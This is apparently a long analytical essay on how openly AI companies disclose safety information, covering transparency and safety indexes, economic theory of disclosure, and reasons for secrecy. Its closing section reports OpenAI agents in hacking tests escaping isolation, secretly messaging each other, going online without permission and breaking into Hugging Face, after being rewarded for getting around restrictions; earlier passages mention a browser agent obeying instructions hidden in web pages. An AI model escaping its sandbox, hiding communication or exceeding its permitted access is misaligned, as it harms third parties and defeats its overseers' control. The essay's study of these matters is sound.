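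The average score was 40.7, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral from 55 to 18. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has no score because it did not respond to the researchers.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI could do so with as little harm to its business. IBM put the whole cost of its Granite model at $10 million and had already released the weights, so it had less to lose by describing how it built the model. It also sells to businesses, which want to know what they are buying. Openness seems to depend a good deal on who the customers are. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses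 and consumers.

Some reasons for secrecy are plausible. Google argued that revealing how much computing power it used to train a model could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. But Anthropic's standard reply for 27 of the 100 indicators, that the information was proprietary, is too general to help readers tell a real trade secret from an awkward fact.

### Why the average fell

Much of the 17-point fall came from a change in which companies took part. Of the 14 companies in the 2024 index, nine returned in 2025, and their average fell from about 55 to 49. The five that left had averaged a little over 60, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

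| Change between 2024 and 2025 | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| Five companies left | −3 |
| Nine returning companies scored lower | −6 |
| Four companies joined | −8.5 |

Only about a third of the fall in the headline average came from companies that took part in both years. Among them, IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which makes AI for businesses, gained 16. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI lost 15.5 points on average, and Meta and Mistral accounted for most of that. The best-known developers did score much lower than a year earlier, but the headline average is poor evidence for it.

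A lower score doesn't always mean that a company disclosed less, because the researchers also changed the test. They wrote 55 new indicators, reworked 36 and kept only nine unchanged. Many became harder. A company could once earn a point for clearly describing any several capabilities, but now it had to list the ones it had specifically trained the model for. Some indicators became easier, such as one that now required a company to name only its five largest data sources of each kind. Wan and colleagues do not estimate how much these changes lowered scores, so we can't say how much of the six-point fall they explain. Scores could still rise on the revised list, as IBM's and Writer's did.

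The researchers also changed how they gathered information. In 2024 every company wrote its own report. In 2025 seven did, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others 25. To test whether the companies that refused to write reports were simply more secretive, the researchers looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others 3.5. This suggests that the companies that refused were somewhat more secretive, but that much of the gap came from the reports, in which a company can disclose things for the first time.

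Mistral's fall in score is hard to interpret because it wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship changed from a model with public weights to one without them. Neither change explains Meta's fall, since Meta wrote a report both times and released the weights of both flagships. Harder indicators may have lowered Meta's score somewhat, but Meta also disclosed less. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and no longer said how many chips it had used for training. OpenAI named Microsoft as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025.

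### Openness about safety

On a narrow count, 17 of the 100 indicators concern safety. Five cover a model's risks, five cover the company's measures against them, and seven cover monitoring after release, such as reporting incidents and rewarding people who find flaws. A broader count would add rules on acceptable use, whistleblower protection and a few others, for a total of about a third of the list.

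A company's overall score is a poor guide to how it did on these 17 safety points. OpenAI came seventh overall with 35 points, but its 12 safety points put it second, behind IBM's 16 and just ahead of Anthropic's 11. Writer scored twice as high as OpenAI overall but got only ten of the safety points. It did well partly by earning all nine points for disclosing computing power and its environmental effects, on which OpenAI and Anthropic got none. OpenAI's total of 35 mostly reflects its failure to disclose information about data and chips, so it is weak evidence that the company hides its safety work.

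The way companies report their tests is better evidence for that criticism. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests when they released their models, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI did the same for tests of risk. Three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, and none gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat those tests. Wan and colleagues seem right that companies have a commercial reason to disclose less about risks than capabilities, since good capability results help sell a model and a published risk can help someone sue.

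Even the safety indicators measure only disclosure. A company earns the same point whether it reports that its model is dangerous or harmless. One indicator outside the 17 comes close to measuring safety effort, because it covers how a company divides computing power among the teams that build and release a model. DeepSeek, IBM and Writer earned that point. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that 6 per cent of its research computing power went to safety, which might earn it at least some credit in a later edition.

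### What the makers of agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents that were on the market at the end of 2025. They include chatbots that can use tools, web browsers that fill in forms or make purchases, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The researchers tried to complete 45 fields of information about each agent, including eight on safety.

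They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Across all the agents, 135 of the 240 safety fields were empty. Developers published capability benchmark scores for nine agents and internal safety results for five. The gap is real but smaller than "25 out of 30" suggests, because developers published neither for most agents. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar imbalance a year earlier, although it used different criteria for choosing agents.

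The researchers counted only information about the agent itself, not about the model inside it. An agent's behaviour depends on its tools, its memory and how much it can do without permission, as well as on the model. A model that is harmless in a chat window could do a lot of damage with access to someone's email. Most of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so a small company might reply that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has already tested the model, which is a partial defence.

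Once a user gives Perplexity's Comet browser a task, it carries on without asking for approval. The researchers found no published safety evaluation of Comet. Outside security researchers found that it would follow instructions hidden in a web page as if they came from the user. Perplexity had published research on defending against such attacks, but no results for Comet.

Most of the 30 agents come from companies that don't train frontier models, so the figure of 25 is much better evidence about the wider industry than about the leading developers. Only four agents had their own system cards, and they came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was the only one for which the researchers could fill in all eight safety fields. They could fill in one field each for Manus and the agent from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

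Some of the tests missing from the index may exist. The researchers labelled empty fields "none found" rather than "none" and gave the developers four weeks to correct them, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents that companies use only internally. It would therefore have excluded the agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests in July 2026, even though they turned out to be more dangerous than most products.

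### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026 for the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, although not every expert graded every domain.

| | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall score |
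|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
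| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

Each letter grade stands for a number, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. Anthropic's six domain grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. Its published score is slightly higher, probably because the institute rounds averages down when it turns them into letters. Small differences can therefore change a grade. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute gives it a C in its table but a C+ in part of its text.

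All six domains count equally, so publishing information counts as much as having a plan to control superhuman AI. Including information sharing barely changes the ranking, though. If we drop it and average the other five grades, Alibaba moves ahead of Z.ai, which had led it by only 0.01 points, and the rest of the order stays the same. Disclosure still affects the result, because the evidence in the other five domains also comes largely from what companies publish.

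The names of the domains can also mislead. The "information sharing" domain includes a company's position on proposed laws, and reviewers criticised OpenAI under it for opposing a Californian AI safety bill. The criticism may be fair, but a company can lobby against a law and still be open about its models.

### The grades for existential safety

The companies did worst on existential safety, meaning their preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities. This domain covers a company's published strategy, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. No company scored above a D+ in the table, and six of the nine got an F, although the institute's text puts the highest grade at C-.

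The reviewers said that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" and did better than the others only because of their research and support for outsiders. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The D+ therefore seems to reflect a fair amount of effort without a plan that the reviewers believed would work, so it isn't proof that Anthropic does little safety research.

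The grade also doesn't distinguish a company that neglects the problem from one that works on it and fails because it is hard. If nobody knows how to control a superhuman system, no company will have a credible plan, however hard it tries. That would still be alarming, and it could be a reason to stop building such systems.

Some of the evidence has changed since June. OpenAI's new monitoring system and Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work would probably help the companies in this domain, while the Hugging Face break-in would count against OpenAI. The institute published earlier editions in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025, so at that pace the next would appear around the end of 2026.

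### Reviewers' discretion and the institute's views

The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. Suppose a company earns an A on safety benchmarks but an F for how it handles real incidents. A reviewer who gives benchmarks three-quarters of the weight would award a 3.0 (B), while one who gives incidents three-quarters would award a 1.0 (D). Both could defend their choice, and averaging the two grades doesn't show which weighting is better.

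Discretion is useful because an expert can ignore an indicator that reveals little about a particular company. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers agreed or whether one harsh grade pulled down an average. It could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers.

Some of the reviewers have strong views about the industry. In the Future of Life Institute's online summary, reviewer David Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". He may be right, and experts can be expected to have opinions. A reviewer who thinks all the companies are reckless will probably give them all lower grades, but this may not change their ranking.

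The institute's views can also affect the ranking. One indicator rewards companies whose leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Mistral's leaders play these risks down, and Mistral came last. If its leaders are right about the risks, some of Mistral's low grades matter much less. The index is based on the assumption that they are wrong. Many AI researchers would agree with the institute, but using the grades to show that the risks are serious would be circular.

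Another indicator covers whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. Another gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, each could change the overall score by at most about 0.07 points. That wouldn't affect Anthropic's lead, but Z.ai, which answered the survey, finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which did not.

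The survey can matter more than this because the answers also provide evidence for other domains. Meta and Google DeepMind used it to share unpublished details of their whistleblowing policies. In 2026, xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the index began, and it dropped from fourth place to seventh. The missing response may have contributed to the drop, but reviewers also had reports that people had used xAI's Grok chatbot to create sexualised images of minors on a large scale.

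### From a grade to a judgement about safety

The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. A company has to tell reviewers about its safety work to get a high grade, so a high grade is good evidence of safe practice to the extent that the company's claims are honest. A low grade is weaker evidence of poor practice, because the company might be like the invented Alder, which does a lot of safety work but publishes little about it.

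We might hope that a second scorecard would settle the matter. Eight companies appear in both the Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index.

| | Transparency Index, out of 100 | Its 17 safety indicators | AI Safety Index, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 11 | 2.66 |
| Google | 41 | 6 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 12 | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Meta | 31 | 3 | 1.32 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 0.87 |
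| Mistral | 18 | 4 | 0.33 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0.65 |

The same three companies lead both indexes, but this doesn't independently confirm that they are the safest, because a secretive company with excellent safety practices would do badly on both. The indexes do measure different things, as DeepSeek's results show. It does fairly well on transparency because it releases its weights and describes its computing power, but it earned only two of the 17 safety points, and the institute's reviewers found almost no safety work to assess.

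Grades for practice also don't measure how much risk a company creates. The institute's reviewers apply the same standard to every company, whatever its size. A company with weak models and no safety team could get an F and still pose less danger than one with a C+ and a model that can break into other firms' computers. The institute kept DeepSeek in the index even though it had no model among the ten most capable when the companies were chosen. Readers deciding which company to worry about most would need both the grade and an estimate of what each company's models can do.

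The current harms domain, which includes benchmark scores and real incidents, comes closest to measuring results. The institute warns that benchmarks miss many kinds of harm and treats them as a minimum. It doesn't adjust incidents for the number of users, which makes them hard to compare. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will probably be involved in more tragedies than one with a few million, even if it is safer per user.

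Trends between editions need the same caution as those in the Transparency Index. In 2026 the institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between December 2025 and July 2026. A change that small could come from the new indicators, the new reviewer or something OpenAI did.

### Chinese companies and national rules

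American companies often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies work under binding rules. These rules require them to register algorithms with the government, assess the security of some services before launch and label AI-generated content. Much of what they report goes to regulators instead of the public. The institute accepts that this may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary commitments, and it gave the reviewers a summary of the rules.

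The rules can raise a Chinese company's grade as well as lower it. The institute says that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. This seems a little ungenerous, since the public benefits when a company tests its product, even if a rule forced it to.

But the rules can't explain all the low grades. The institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addressed the risks of frontier AI. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek are therefore unlikely to have got an F for risk assessment just because they had sent their dangerous-capability tests to a regulator. They may have done such tests without publishing them, but Chinese law did not specifically require the tests.

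Differing definitions add to the confusion. Staufer and colleagues list Z.ai as the only one of five Chinese developers with a published safety or trust framework. The Future of Life Institute says Z.ai has no safety framework and should publish one. Both could be right, because the first category is broader, but they give very different impressions of the company.

### Whether openness invites criticism

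A company might reasonably worry that disclosing more will give critics more to attack. When OpenAI disclosed that its outside tests had finished only after broad internal use began, the institute recommended that it assess the risks of such use earlier. DeepSeek, which did not answer the survey, received no such recommendation, though it may test later than OpenAI or not at all.

OpenAI's frank answer drew a specific criticism, but the company still got a C+ for risk assessment, while DeepSeek's silence led to an F. The governance domain shows the same pattern. Reviewers cited retaliation complaints or the suppression of dissent at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, yet all three scored higher than DeepSeek and Mistral, where nobody had reported such incidents. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat a blank record, with some finding little to evaluate and others noting that there were no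 known incidents of retaliation.

Reviewers sometimes praised frankness. They credited Alibaba with disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave, and said it had properly handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. On the Transparency Index, an unflattering disclosure can't lower a company's score, because the researchers award points for disclosure alone.

A company that cared only about its scores would usually do better to disclose, but openness also carries risks, mainly from lawsuits, competitors and news coverage. A journalist can write a vivid story about a model that a company's own system card describes as deceptive, but has much less to say about a company that published no system card. The scorecards partly correct for this by listing that company too and giving it an F.

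Scorecards have only a weak corrective effect if companies face no consequences for their scores. Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of their index, between 31 and 46. They suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, scorecards may persuade the most secretive companies to disclose a little more, but do little to move the others beyond the industry norm.

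## What a company's silence proves

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave DeepSeek an F for risk assessment largely because it had published almost nothing for them to assess. Olson reasoned similarly when four companies declined to give her staff figures. Both inferences depend on premise 4 of the critics' argument, that silence suggests there is little to show. Economists have a well-known argument for that premise.

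### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. Buyers can't look inside, but they know that the seller has counted the apples. He is allowed to stay silent but not to lie. If he says nothing, sensible buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Any seller with something in the box therefore does best to reveal the full number, even if he has no competitors.

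In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved much the same for a salesman who can choose which facts about a product to report. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman can do no better than to report everything relevant. Economists call this process unravelling.

Suppose three AI companies have 21, 9 and 3 per cent of their staff on safety. The public knows the three figures but not which company each belongs to, and it thinks better of companies with higher shares. If all three stay silent, the public assumes each has the average, 11 per cent. That makes the company with 21 per cent look worse than it is, so it publishes its figure. The public now knows that the other two average 6 per cent. The company with 9 per cent is above that average, so it publishes too. Only the company with 3 per cent stays silent, and by then everyone can work out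 its figure.

Critics would be right to treat a company's refusal to disclose its safety work as an admission of low effort only if outsiders could check the company's claims, disclosure had few drawbacks for the company, and the audience knew the company had the information and drew the right conclusion from its silence.

### Whether the conditions hold for AI companies

Grossman's example of a claim that is hard to check is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. OpenAI's statement that it has large and growing safety teams is somewhat similar. A number would be better, but outsiders would still have to trust the company's count and its definition of safety work. We saw that one company could report anything from 3 to 24 per cent without lying. A careful company gains less by publishing an honest figure if careless companies can publish flattering ones.

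In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) accept that outsiders would find it hard to verify reports on how companies use AI internally. But they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because published statements leave a record that regulators can return to if they prove false. That reason seems partly true.

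Grossman showed that when buyers can't check quality, a seller can offer a warranty instead. A lawyer who can't prove that he is good can charge $10,000 if he wins and only $1,000 if he loses. An AI company could promise to pay for any harm its models cause, and we might learn more from its willingness to do so than from a headcount. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a large part of the population, so a warranty works worst for the risks that worry critics most.

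Publishing a staff number costs almost nothing in itself, but it may lead to bad press, lawsuits or help for rivals. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that such harm prevents unravelling only if it is so large that some companies would do better to let everyone assume the worst about them. In the example of the three companies, if the middling company loses 5 points of reputation by publishing, it ends up with 4. That is still better than the 3 it would get if the public took it for the worst company, so it publishes. If it would lose 7 points, it would end up with only 2, so it stays silent and the public can't distinguish it from the worst.

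If the drawbacks of publishing amount to 5 points, the middling company's decision depends on how suspicious the public is. The company has no reason to publish if the public credits silent companies with 6 per cent, but it does if the public assumes 3 per cent. Pointing to some drawback of disclosure is therefore not enough to justify a company's silence. The drawback also has to outweigh what the company would gain by correcting people's suspicions.

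Unravelling also fails when the audience doesn't know how much the company knows. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes several models with this result, starting with one that Dye published in 1985. Suppose six in ten companies at every level of safety effort have never counted their safety staff. The public would then assume that about 9.5 per cent of a silent company's staff work on safety, so a middling company that had counted 9 per cent would look slightly better if it stayed silent.

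It is not very plausible that companies don't know how much staff and computing power they use for safety, as we saw with Anthropic's objection to Glass.ai's count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request, points out that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use.

Test results are different, because outsiders often don't know which tests a company ran. Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. A company that ran 40 tests and described the ten most reassuring would look the same as one that ran only those ten. Milgrom also found that if the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman may report only the most favourable ones. Readers of a 200-page system card are in roughly that position if they stop after the summary.

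The last condition concerns the audience. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people choose AI products when they know little about their quality. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Participants who were told nothing about quality used AI too little when few of the systems were poor and too much when many were, and they improved only slightly with practice. Accuracy scores helped participants a great deal, even though the scores left out another part of quality.

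The experiment had no sellers who chose what to reveal, so it did not test unravelling directly. But it suggests that people often misjudge undisclosed quality and may not assume the worst. If the public gives quiet companies the benefit of the doubt, those companies lose little by keeping quiet. Erlei and colleagues also note that in other markets unravelling often stops partway. With nutrition labels, for example, makers of healthier foods tend to disclose voluntarily and makers of less healthy ones often don't, so silence in that market suggests a less healthy product but doesn't prove it.

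### Whether good news pays

The audience also has to reward good news. Grossman's buyers pay more for more apples, but someone choosing a coding assistant may not pay more because its maker employs more alignment researchers. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that users of AI and secure software understand too little about safety and security to create much demand for them, which leaves companies with weak incentives. Delaney and colleagues, however, think a good reputation for safety probably helps a company attract customers and talented staff. If so, a company with an impressive number has a reason to publish it.

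An audience can also use good news against the company that reveals it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers a buyer who can prove how much she values a product before the seller names a price. If she proves she values it highly, the seller may charge her more, so her silence doesn't necessarily mean she values it little. Similarly, an AI company that showed it could spare a fifth of its staff for safety work might face demands to spare a third, and its investors might ask why it needed so many employees.

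Announcing good news can even make a company look worse. Harbaugh and To (2005) found that people who barely qualify for a distinction have the most reason to mention it, so those who are already well regarded may prefer not to. They tested the theory by checking whether academics call themselves "Doctor" or "Professor" in their voicemail greetings. The theory might explain why a company that everyone already trusted never talked about safety, but it doesn't fit companies that regularly tell the public that safety is a top priority.

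### How much silence should change our minds

Suppose 100 companies make a high effort on safety and 100 make a low effort, and that 30 per cent of the high-effort companies and 10 per cent of the low-effort companies publish staff numbers. Then 70 high-effort and 90 low-effort companies stay silent, so a silent company has a 70 in 160 chance, or about 44 per cent, of making a high effort. The chance was 50 per cent before we knew the company was silent, so its silence lowers our estimate by only about six points.

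If instead 90 per cent of the high-effort companies publish, only ten of them are silent, alongside the same 90 low-effort companies. The chance that a silent company is a high-effort one falls to 10 per cent.

| High-effort companies that publish | Low-effort companies that publish | Chance of high effort, if silent | Chance of high effort, if it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
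| 30% | 10% | 44% | 75% |
| 2% | 1% | just under 50% | 67% |

When hardly any companies publish, silence is almost worthless as evidence, and one company that publishes gives us more information than all the companies that don't. None of the four companies that Olson asked gave her a number. If some of them make a high effort, publication must be uncommon even among high-effort companies, and the top row of the table can't be right. The silence would also fit all four making a low effort, but a critic who claims that would need other evidence.

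A rough test using the Future of Life Institute's survey gives the opposite of what unravelling predicts. Of the five companies that returned the survey, Anthropic had the highest overall score and Z.ai the lowest, but only Z.ai gave a number for its safety staff.

Whether a company returned the survey at all was a better guide to its score. The five companies that returned it averaged 1.83 out of 4.3, while the four that didn't averaged 0.58. Some of the difference comes from the grading, because responding itself helps a company's grades. Nine companies is also a very small sample, and the scores mostly reflect practice and disclosure rather than effort. Still, a company that ignores every question seems more suspicious than one that answers most of them but leaves out its headcount.

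It also matters whether anyone has asked the company for the information. Delaney and colleagues mention that some research goes unpublished for mundane reasons, such as the trouble of writing it up. A company might likewise never have thought of publishing its safety headcount. That explanation fails once a journalist has asked for the number and the company has replied only that her estimate is too low. Such a refusal should lower our estimate of the company's safety effort somewhat more than ordinary silence does, although the company may just have expected her to write a hostile column whatever it said.

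Silence could become more informative over time. After Anthropic published the safety share of its research computing power, any rival with a clearly higher share had a reason to publish too. If none does for years, it will be more reasonable to suspect that their shares are lower, though still not certain. Most people think 6 per cent sounds small, so a rival with 8 per cent might not expect much praise for publishing it.

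### Reasons for secrecy

A company may have good reasons to withhold information about safety, but a reason makes its silence weaker evidence of low effort only if it also applies to companies that work hard on safety. Fear of helping attackers does, since careful companies have filters to protect. Fear of embarrassment applies mainly to companies with something embarrassing to hide, so it doesn't make their silence less suspicious.

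OpenAI's safety framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, allows the company to redact or summarise its published test results where necessary "to protect intellectual property or safety". Safety is a good reason to withhold some details. If OpenAI published every prompt that got past its biological filters, people would use them. Charnock and colleagues separate alignment methods, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Companies can usually describe alignment methods without revealing specific weaknesses, but the details of a safeguard may help someone evade it. A description of how a developer monitors its models could also help a model evade that monitoring.

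This reason has limits too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes from experience in computer security that "security through obscurity" won't work for AI, and that reporting flaws responsibly can make systems safer. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic benefited from giving him access, though it didn't have to show the systems to everybody.

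*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that, as AI makes searching for software flaws very easy, attackers will find them with or without disclosure. If that is right, secrecy will protect weak safeguards for less and less time. But finding a weakness still takes more time and skill than reading about it, so it makes sense for a company to fix a weakness before publishing it.

Protecting trade secrets justifies withholding some kinds of information more than others. Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosing how a company divides its computing power could reveal a new training run long before release. Rivals who saw a company shift computing power towards AI-run research might also speed up their own. Delaney and colleagues add that some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it could help competitors or foreign governments.

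These points hardly apply to a company's total safety staff. The total might reveal a little about strategy, since a sudden doubling could suggest that the company had built something dangerous. But publishing it once a year, or a few months late, would remove most of that problem. Companies also reveal much more in their job ads. Epoch AI's analysis of open roles found a cluster that mentioned robotics, which implied ambitions well beyond chatbots. A company willing to reveal that to its rivals can't plausibly say that the size of its alignment team is too sensitive to share.

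A lawyer suing an AI company could use a very low number of safety staff as evidence of negligence, but a high number would probably help the defence. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives a company with few safety staff more reason to keep the number secret. With test results, a careful company may have more to fear, because a company that looks hard for problems will have more alarming documents than one that never looked. Charnock and colleagues report METR's concern that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. That would be seriously harmful, and it is a reason to allow confidential reports on some subjects.

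Companies can also say that a figure would mislead the public because nobody agrees on what counts as safety work. This is true, but they could publish their definition with the figure. A company could report one number for research on severe risks and another for safety work in the broad sense, with a note on part-time work. Publishing nothing also misleads people, because they rely on outside estimates that the company itself considers wrong. Z.ai gave a similar excuse when it told the Future of Life Institute that it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control but had not published it because the field was changing quickly and the solutions were uncertain. It could have published the plan with those caveats.

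The table sets out roughly how far each reason applies.

| Information | Could help attackers | Could help rivals | Could hurt in court | Misleading without a definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of safety staff | Hardly | A little | Mainly if low | Yes |
| Safety's share of spending or computing power | Hardly | A little | Mainly if low | Yes |
| Computing power for each project | Hardly | Yes | Hardly | Somewhat |
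| Alignment methods | A little | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Summaries of test results | A little | A little | Yes | Somewhat |
| Test questions, jailbreaks and filter designs | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Who can stop a release | Hardly | Hardly | Mainly if nobody can | No |

Silence about jailbreaks and filter designs is therefore almost no evidence of how much effort a company makes, because a careful company would keep quiet too. Silence about staff and spending, however, is good evidence against very high effort, since a company with a third of its staff on safety would probably have mentioned it. It is much weaker evidence about whether the real share is 4 per cent or 12, because neither number would impress the public enough to make publishing clearly worthwhile. Premise 4 is true only in this limited form, so the critics can't use it to conclude that there is little effort from the fact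 that we know of little.

### Whether the public is owed an answer

Secrecy could be wrong even if the companies are doing a great deal of safety work. Customers who dislike a company's silence can buy from someone else, but even people who have never used a chatbot can't escape the risk that someone will use one to make a biological weapon, or that a model will get out of its developer's control. They didn't agree to this risk, and much of the profit from taking it goes to other people. We normally think that those who impose a serious risk on others owe them some account of what they are doing about it. People who live next to a chemical plant have a claim to know what it stores and what would happen in a fire, even if the plant has never had an accident.

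A further reason applies to companies that use safety to win trust. When Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company devotes a substantial fraction of its efforts to the risks of AI, he presumably hopes that readers will think better of the company for it, so it seems fair to ask him what the fraction is. A company that never mentioned safety would avoid this complaint, but the people exposed to its risks could still object to its silence, as a chemical plant's neighbours could.

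Even if AI companies owe the public only safety, and not information, the public can't tell whether it is getting that safety unless somebody outside the companies has the relevant facts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability or repair any harm, and it discusses critics who warn of "transparency washing", in which companies become more open without becoming any safer. But it argues that public information lets governments, journalists, campaigners and academics jointly put pressure on companies, which makes disclosure more likely to lead to accountability.

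Another objection is that a company can do its duty by telling a regulator in confidence. This seems right for the design of a biological filter, because publishing it would make the public less safe. Concern for the public normally supports disclosure, but here it supports secrecy. That reason for secrecy doesn't apply to a staff total, since publishing it endangers nobody. The public also has an interest in knowing whether the regulator is doing its job, which is hard to judge when all the evidence is confidential.

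*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes some arrangements between secrecy and full publication for evaluators who work inside a company. The evaluators could keep editorial control of a public report, while the company had a limited time to correct errors and ask for redactions. Or the company could keep the right to block the findings but would have to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment. Even this weaker arrangement would make silence more informative, because the public would know that the company had findings and chose to withhold them. A company with good findings would have a stronger reason to release them, much as unravelling predicts.

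Staff numbers may not be the most important thing to disclose. Charnock and colleagues chose four questions about models used internally that they think companies could answer with little burden or risk. They would ask which worrying behaviours a company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it has, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. If that proportion were 2 per cent, the public would learn more about its risk from that figure than from an exact count of alignment researchers.

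The California report argues that the companies could be more open without giving up the other things they value. That is plausible for most of what the public needs, including staff totals, test summaries and the names of the bodies that can stop a release. Withholding this information is a failing in a company that exposes the public to severe risks, whatever its silence shows about its effort, but it is a smaller failing than neglecting the risks. Alder, the invented company with excellent safety practices and three-page system cards, should publish more, but the public would have far more reason to complain about Birch.

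## What incidents and employees have brought to light

A company can decline to say how many safety staff it has, but it has less control over what people learn when one of its models breaks into someone else's computers, as models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all did in 2026. Some safeguard failed each time, so we can learn something about safety practice from these incidents. We can also judge how open each company was if we know when it found out and what led it to tell the public.

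### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using tasks so hard that some may have had no solution. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to get online and exchange messages. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

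OpenAI was slow to understand the incident but disclosed it quickly once it did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams had noticed an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and agents going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents overloaded an internal service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and testing resumed. The leaders who dealt with the problem did not realise that the agents had been communicating.

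OpenAI was already monitoring its models' reasoning in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these tests of hacking ability. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may slightly overstate what its monitoring could have done at the time, because the company has since used lessons from the incident to improve it. Still, the lapse looks more like a failure to use existing safeguards than a lack of research.

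OpenAI removed some of the other protections to learn what the models could do without them, but that made it more important to keep the models isolated. Training may also have contributed to the problem. OpenAI found that models had sometimes earned rewards after getting around restrictions, which would encourage them to do it again.

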